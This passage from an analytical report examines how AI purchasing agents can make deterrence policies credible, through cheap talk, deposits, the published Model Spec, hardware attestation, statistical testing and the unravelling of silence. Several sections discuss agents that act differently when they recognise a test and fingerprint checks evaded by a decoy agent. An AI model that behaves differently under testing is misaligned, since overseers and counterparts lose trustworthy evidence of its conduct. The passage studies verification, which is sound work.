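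Better evidence protects the innocent more than clearer wording does. If the manufacturer repaired the log so that false alarms occurred in only one month in twelve, suspending after slightly more than half of alarms would be enough to deter the supplier, and mistaken suspensions would fall to about 4% of months. Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence, even when the defender cannot commit to a response in advance.

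Other improvements help only a manufacturer that has committed itself. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that a quarter of deliberate overdrafts leave a trace that no recording error could produce. If it decides how to respond only after an alarm, it becomes less sure of the supplier's guilt when there is no trace, since a guilty supplier might have left one. It therefore suspends less often after those alarms, and the supplier responds by overdrawing in one month in three instead of one in four. A committed manufacturer can instead suspend every time it finds the trace and after slightly more than a third of the other alarms. The supplier still has no reason to overdraw, and mistaken suspensions fall from about 17% of months to about 8%.

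The same economists gave the American government similar advice. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and forbearance when it is not. They warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that hitting back hard at every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a catastrophic conflict. But in the quota case, complete forbearance would go too far. If the agent ignored every alarm that lacked the trace, the supplier would expect a suspension only one time in four and would go back to overdrawing.

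Adding a milder response for doubtful cases, such as a warning, may not avoid the problem. Baliga and colleagues find that gaining a weaker weapon can leave a defender worse off if it decides how to respond only after an attack. Such a defender will be tempted to use the weaker weapon whenever it is unsure, even when it would otherwise have retaliated in full, and attackers will take this into account. The manufacturer can prevent this by fixing in advance which evidence leads to a warning and which to a suspension.

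The model also ends once the defender has retaliated, so an innocent party that is punished never responds. The figures therefore include mistaken punishments but not any conflict that might follow. A wrongly suspended supplier can withhold a shipment, and whether it does may depend on what it thinks the suspension means.

The wording of a published rule can matter here. If the manufacturer has announced that it suspends suppliers who overdraw, an innocent supplier who is suspended will conclude that the manufacturer is lying or has broken its own rule. If it has instead announced that its agent suspends access when the log shows more than 50 excess hours, and the agent sends the log entry with the notice, the supplier can check the entry against its own records and find the error. The supplier still can't use the machines until somebody corrects the log, so the manufacturer should also publish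 how to dispute an entry and how quickly it will respond.

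## Can an AI agent's declaration be believed, and can its ambiguity last?

A promise to correct a faulty log entry within a day reassures an innocent supplier only if the supplier believes it, but a dishonest manufacturer would make the same promise. Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it.

In the worked example, Agent B strikes first if it estimates at least a 20% chance that Agent A will attack. Suppose B's estimate starts at 30%, and A then pledges never to attack first. If all peaceful and aggressive agents make this pledge, B learns nothing from it and its estimate stays at 30%. If only half of the aggressive agents make it, B's estimate falls to about 18% (0.15 out of 0.85) and B does not strike. But an aggressive agent that realizes this will start making the pledge too, because it benefits when B waits. The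 pledge remains informative only if something discourages aggressive agents from making it.

### Paying to be believed

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies this problem for states. Patell and Guest suppose that the United States may soon have AI powerful enough to overturn the balance of power. Rivals who expect to lose their independence might start a war to prevent this, so the United States would want to convince them that it would hold back. Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as standard cheap talk, though they think officials reveal something when they state the same aims consistently. They then use the political scientist Quek's classification to consider four kinds of cost that might make a promise of restraint more convincing.

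An invented example shows how the four differ. The manufacturer is installing software that will let its agent lock the supplier out of all the shared machines. The supplier can end the partnership before the software is ready, which would leave the manufacturer with 0. If the supplier stays, the partnership is worth 5 to the manufacturer. An aggressive manufacturer would gain another 10 from a lockout, while a restrained one would gain nothing, so it would never carry one out.

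| How the manufacturer backs its promise | Restrained manufacturer gets | Aggressive one gets if it keeps the promise | Aggressive one gets if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Tying hands: a penalty of 12 for any lockout | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Sunk cost: spending 4 now | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Instalment costs: spending 1 in each of the next four months | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Reducible cost: a deposit of 12, forfeited after a lockout | 5 | 5 | 3 |

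Sunk and instalment costs fail because the manufacturer pays them whatever it does later, so they give it no reason to keep its word. Raising the sunk cost to 6 would make matters worse, because a restrained manufacturer has only 5 to gain from being trusted, and so only an aggressive one would pay. Patell and Guest make the same point about states, arguing that an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war and so will always match what a restrained state spends.

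The penalty and the deposit both work in the example because each is 12, which is more than the 10 gained from a lockout. If either were only 8, an aggressive manufacturer would break its promise and come out 2 ahead. A penalty also requires someone willing and able to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival if the United States benefited, and note that a dominant country might no longer care what others thought of it. A deposit avoids this weakness because the state has already handed it over.

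Deposits have other problems. A state could wait until it got its money back and then attack, or it could take the deposit back by force. The deposit must also outweigh the gains from aggression but be small enough for a government to agree to it. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Deposits are easier to arrange between two companies, because a bank can hold the money and neither company expects to become stronger than the courts.

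Patell and Guest also identify two ways any such signal can lose credibility. In the "power shift" problem, a loss that looks large today is small beside what the state could gain once it has powerful AI. In the "type shift" problem, the state changes, because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones. An AI agent is especially prone to the second problem, since its developer can replace the underlying model overnight.

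Reassurance can be useful even if it is incomplete. Agent B's estimate of the chance of a first strike only needs to fall below 20%, and Patell and Guest are similarly more hopeful about reassuring rivals who are unsure what American AI will be able to do. But they warn that some reassuring measures could suggest that new weapons are coming. For example, a manufacturer that promises its supplier not to misuse its lockout software also reveals that the software exists.

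### What developers publish about their models

AI developers already publish long statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its similar document a "constitution". Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into these documents. They think such a provision would carry some weight even if Americans could easily get around it, and more if the government had to follow a public process to remove it.

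A supplier that knows the purchasing agent runs on an OpenAI model can learn from the Model Spec how the agent should treat instructions. The October 2025 version ranks the instructions a model may receive (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by rules OpenAI can vary, instructions from the business that built the application, instructions from the user, and finally guidelines that context can override. Text that reaches the model through its tools has no authority by default, so the supplier's agent can't give the purchasing agent orders, even by claiming that thousands of people will die if it doesn't obey.

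OpenAI also barred its models from pursuing goals of their own, including self-preservation, accumulating computing power, and acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. A purchasing agent that obeys this rule will suspend a supplier's access only if that follows from the manufacturer's instructions, not because it thinks cheats deserve punishment. OpenAI also asked for actions that are proportionate and easy to reverse, which favours a warning over a cancelled contract.

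The rules on deception and manipulation are less reassuring to a counterpart. OpenAI prohibited hacking, deception and the acquisition of resources "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions", so the supplier would have to know whether the manufacturer had authorised any of these acts and whether a higher rule forbade them anyway. OpenAI also promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". That promise appears in a principle about keeping humanity in control of AI, and it is hard to tell whether it would stop one purchasing agent from bluffing another.

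The supplier cannot learn from any of this how many excess hours lead to a suspension. The Model Spec leaves that to the manufacturer, which is sensible for a document that covers millions of uses, but it means that publishing the spec does not disclose the response policy. Even where OpenAI sets limits, its examples may not show exactly where they lie. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version, criticized many of the examples for having obvious answers.

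### How the agent can differ from the document

OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, so a counterpart can't rely on it to describe how an agent is disposed to act. The models in Payne's simulated crises also acted differently from what they had declared, so even a sincere statement of intended behaviour can be a poor forecast.

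The document changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) add another on 29 October 2026. At least three of these five revisions changed guidance that matters to counterparts. The first introduced rules on staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects, the second allowed models to treat some tool outputs as having implicit authority, and the latest revised the side-effects guidance again. OpenAI also instructed each model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones, so a supplier that reads the newest version may be dealing with an agent that follows an older one.

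An agent's behaviour can change even when the document doesn't. In January 2026, OpenAI lowered the default thinking time of one of its models and unintentionally reduced a second setting, which it restored on 4 February. When it removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT that March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. These changes affected people using ChatGPT rather than companies trading through agents, but similar changes could make a counterpart's year of experience with an agent out of date without anyone announcing a new policy. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by promising suppliers to keep the same version for the length of a contract, or to warn them before changing it.

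Hidden instructions are a bigger gap, because they contain the part of the policy that the supplier most wants to know. The manufacturer writes instructions that the supplier never sees, and OpenAI may add messages that the manufacturer doesn't see either. For its own consumer products, OpenAI promised to be open about important rules and significant changes to them, including changes made through such messages. It encouraged businesses that build on its models to do the same but did not require it. Two agents running the same model under the same published document can therefore have opposite policies, for example if one manufacturer writes "suspend after any overdraft" and another writes "never suspend a supplier of essential parts".

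The supplier could test the agent, but an agent may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI told its models to act as if their side effects were real even when they were probably in a simulation, partly so that researchers could measure safety properly. A model that follows OpenAI's other instructions imperfectly may follow this one imperfectly too, which would make tests least reliable for the models that most need testing.

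### What can be verified

To trust a declared policy, a supplier needs evidence about what the agent's files contain, whether those files are the ones in use, and what the agent does when someone provokes it. The available methods provide different parts of this evidence.

The easiest method is for the manufacturer to publish the agent's instructions. The published text shows what the manufacturer says it told the agent. The supplier can read the 50-hour clause and look for loopholes, but it can't tell whether the agent received a different text this morning or how the model will interpret "serious overdraft".

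Publishing the model's weights lets the supplier run a copy and observe its behavior, which gives stronger evidence than reading a document. But weights are easy to alter. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. They conclude that a state might have to prove both that a model had the right propensities and that nobody had changed it since. Publication also gives a dishonest supplier unlimited chances to search the copy for weaknesses. Few manufacturers could publish the weights of a model that another company owns.

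*Hardware attestation* lets the supplier check which files a machine has loaded. When the machine loads the agent, a secure chip computes a short fingerprint of the files and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The supplier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published or tested version. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. If the fingerprints match, the supplier knows that the expected files were loaded on that machine at that time, provided it trusts the chip's maker and nobody has tampered with the chip.

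Verifying which model an agent runs does not prove how the agent will behave. An attested model may still misread a log or be swayed by a clever argument. The fingerprint might also omit the manufacturer's instructions or the agent's memory of past deals, either of which could reverse its behaviour. A fingerprint of the weights alone would be the same for an agent told "suspend after any overdraft" and a copy told "never suspend".

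The manufacturer could also run an attested agent for show while an employee or a second program made the real decisions. Patell and Guest raise the same problem for states, which would have to prove both that their known AI systems are harmless and that they have no secret ones. They think the second proof might require intrusive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power across a country. The two firms could instead set up the shared machines to reject any suspension that the attested agent has not signed. Then, at least for suspensions, the supplier would not need to know what else the manufacturer was running.

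The firms could go further and have the machines accept a suspension only after the log shows an overdraft. This resembles the "active shields" that Patell and Guest discuss, which are weapons built to fire only in response to aggression. But it is hard to define "aggression" in terms a machine can detect. In the quota case, one false log entry would be enough for the machines to accept a suspension. Chips that limit what an AI system can do are also at an early stage. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one proposed family, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, might take several more years to develop.

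An independent laboratory can test an agent's behaviour without exposing everything to the supplier. The manufacturer gives the laboratory the model, its instructions and realistic copies of its tools. The laboratory then stages overdrafts of different sizes and publishes how often the agent warned, charged or suspended. The supplier has to trust the laboratory, and the results cover only one version of the agent and one set of cases. They don't show what the agent would do in a case nobody tried, such as an overdraft in the last hour of a contract.

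These methods are more useful together. If the laboratory publishes the fingerprint of everything it tested, including the private instructions, the supplier can check for the same fingerprint before each deal to confirm that it is dealing with the agent the laboratory tested. Proofs about source code could offer more certainty for short programs with explicit rules, but for an agent that runs on a neural network, the evidence about behaviour is still statistical.

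### Estimating a policy that nobody has published

A supplier that can obtain a copy of the purchasing agent can test it without the manufacturer's consent. To estimate how often the agent suspends access after an overdraft of 60 hours, the supplier presents that overdraft to a fresh copy in each of *n* independent trials and counts the suspensions. If the true rate is *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and 385 trials are then enough to bring it down to 5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. If the supplier sees no suspensions in 385 trials, it can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 0.8%.

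A fixed threshold is even easier to find. If the agent always suspends above some whole number of hours between 1 and 100, the supplier can repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range and discard half. Seven tests are enough to identify the number. After that, keeping the threshold secret protects the manufacturer no better than publishing it.

A randomised response is harder to predict, because the supplier can learn its probability from the trials but not the result of the next draw. The supplier must not be able to predict the random numbers, so each draw should come from a source that no copy of the agent contains. A manufacturer that expects its agent to be tested gives up little by publishing the odds, since the supplier could learn them by testing.

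The size of the margin matters when a policy depends on precise odds. In the worked example, B has no reason to take 4 units once the chance of a response is above 25%. Schelling's advice to choose the lowest probability that deters would put A's chance of responding just above this, say at 26%. B would need about 7,400 trials to narrow the margin to 1 percentage point at that rate, and with only 385 it could easily conclude that taking the units was worthwhile. A could choose 35% instead, which B could confirm with far fewer trials, but then more accidents would lead to conflict. If A wants both low odds and reliable deterrence, it needs a better way to prove its odds than letting B test a copy.

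All these figures hold only if the tests resemble real dealings. Suppose the agent suspends access after half of real overdrafts, but recognises 40% of tests and never suspends access in the ones it recognises. The supplier will measure a rate of about 30%, and more trials will only make it more confident in the wrong number. The trials must also be independent. If a copy remembers earlier tests, it may grow suspicious of later ones. And 385 repetitions of the same message are weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a differently worded one.

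The manufacturer can make testing harder without lying. The supplier may have access to the same commercial model but not to the manufacturer's instructions, so it would be testing only part of the agent. The agent's response could also depend on a private fact, such as how many spare parts are in the warehouse. But suppliers can also learn from real disputes. If a thousand manufacturers use the same agent with the same settings, 385 of their overdrafts give about the same precision as 385 tests, without the risk that the agent notices it is being tested. Suppliers would have to share their records to collect this data.

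### When silence becomes an answer

Better verification makes declarations easier to believe, but it also makes silence harder to sustain. Suppose that four manufacturers' agents respond to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of overdrafts, and that each manufacturer can prove its agent's rate at no cost. If all stay silent, suppliers assume the average of 50%. The two strictest manufacturers therefore prove their rates to deter more overdrafts. Suppliers then expect 30% from the silent pair, so the manufacturer at 40% proves its rate too. Suppliers can now infer that the last agent responds to only 20%, even if its manufacturer says nothing. This is *unravelling*, in which silence looks like bad news because those with good news would have disclosed it.

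Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show that unravelling can leave a defender worse off on average. Their model has an abstract defender and attacker. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker does not know which, and chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

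| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |

If the attacker learns nothing more, it expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

Now suppose the defender has an AI adviser that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and wants what is best for the defender. When the defender is strong, the adviser proves it. The attacker then stays away because it prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1, and the defender gets 3. When the adviser proves nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff is −3.5, compared with 2 without the adviser.

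The adviser can't avoid this loss by staying silent in either case. If the attacker expected silence from everyone, it would make only a minor attack, but the adviser of a strong defender could then raise the payoff from 2 to 3 by speaking up. The attacker knows this, so it doesn't treat silence as uninformative. Mattsson and colleagues note that the loss disappears if the adviser can commit in advance to an uninformative policy. The defender then gets 2, the same as with no adviser.

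The loss also depends on the attacker being fairly sure that a strong defender could have proved its strength. With the same payoffs, the attacker prefers a major attack only if it thinks the chance of weakness is above 75%. Suppose 60% of strong defenders have an adviser, and the attacker knows this but can't tell which ones. Of every 100 defenders, 30 prove their strength and 70 are silent. Of those 70, 50 are weak, or about 71%, so the attacker still makes a minor attack and defenders average 2.3. If 80% of strong defenders have an adviser, 50 of the 60 silent defenders are weak, or about 83%. The attacker then switches to a major attack, so silence no longer protects the defenders who can't prove their strength, and the average falls to −3.8.

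An adviser that could commit to a partly informative report would do better than one committed to silence. Suppose it runs a test that strong defenders pass 80% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time, and it always publishes the result. One-third of those who pass are weak, which is just low enough for the attacker to stay away. Three-quarters of those who fail are weak, which is just low enough for the attacker to stop at a minor attack. Sixty per cent of defenders pass, so the average payoff is 2.6. (The attacker is indifferent at both thresholds, so the pass rates would have to change slightly to give it a strict preference in each case.) This works only if a weak defender that fails cannot hide the result and a strong one cannot add further proof afterwards.

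Silence harms the defender less when the attacker still lacks information it needs to win. In another game from the same paper, four states of the world are equally likely. The defender wins in states A and B if it knows which one holds, and the attacker wins in C and D if it knows which one holds. Otherwise, each player wins half the time. If a public adviser always reveals the state, the defender wins in A and B and loses in C and D, which is no better than if the adviser revealed nothing. If the adviser reveals only A and B, the attacker can infer from silence that the state is C or D, but it still has to guess which. This raises the defender's chance of winning from one-half to three-quarters.

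An adviser can leave a defender worse off even when the advice is private. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a defender who can guess between two equally likely states or decline to guess. A wrong guess would be disastrous, so without advice the defender declines. The attacker's best reply then gives the defender a payoff of 3. If an adviser can privately tell the defender the state, the defender always guesses correctly. The attacker never sees the advice, but knowing that the adviser exists is enough for it to anticipate this and change its reply, which leaves the defender with only 2.

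These games have one round and players who calculate perfectly, and the results show what can happen with certain payoffs rather than what usually will. Baliga and Sjöström's small power, for example, could keep silent because others would have taken a display of weapons as a sign that it was crazy. But the games suggest which secrets an AI agent is likely to lose. If a purchasing agent could easily prove that it can suspend access, a supplier will take silence as a sign that it can't. The supplier can infer nothing from the agent's silence about how it would weigh an unusual excuse if the agent has no way to prove that.

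Unravelling can also affect two secrets at once. If manufacturers can prove both that their agents punish overdrafts and that these agents never suspend anyone who hasn't overdrawn, suppliers may suspect a silent manufacturer of being lenient or of planning a lockout.

A manufacturer that wanted to stay ambiguous would therefore need to commit to silence before it knew whether proving the strength of its defences would help it. It could rent machines without attestation hardware, or join an industry agreement under which no member offers such proof. Suppliers would have to believe that it had no other way to produce the proof, so even its ambiguity would depend on a commitment they could check.
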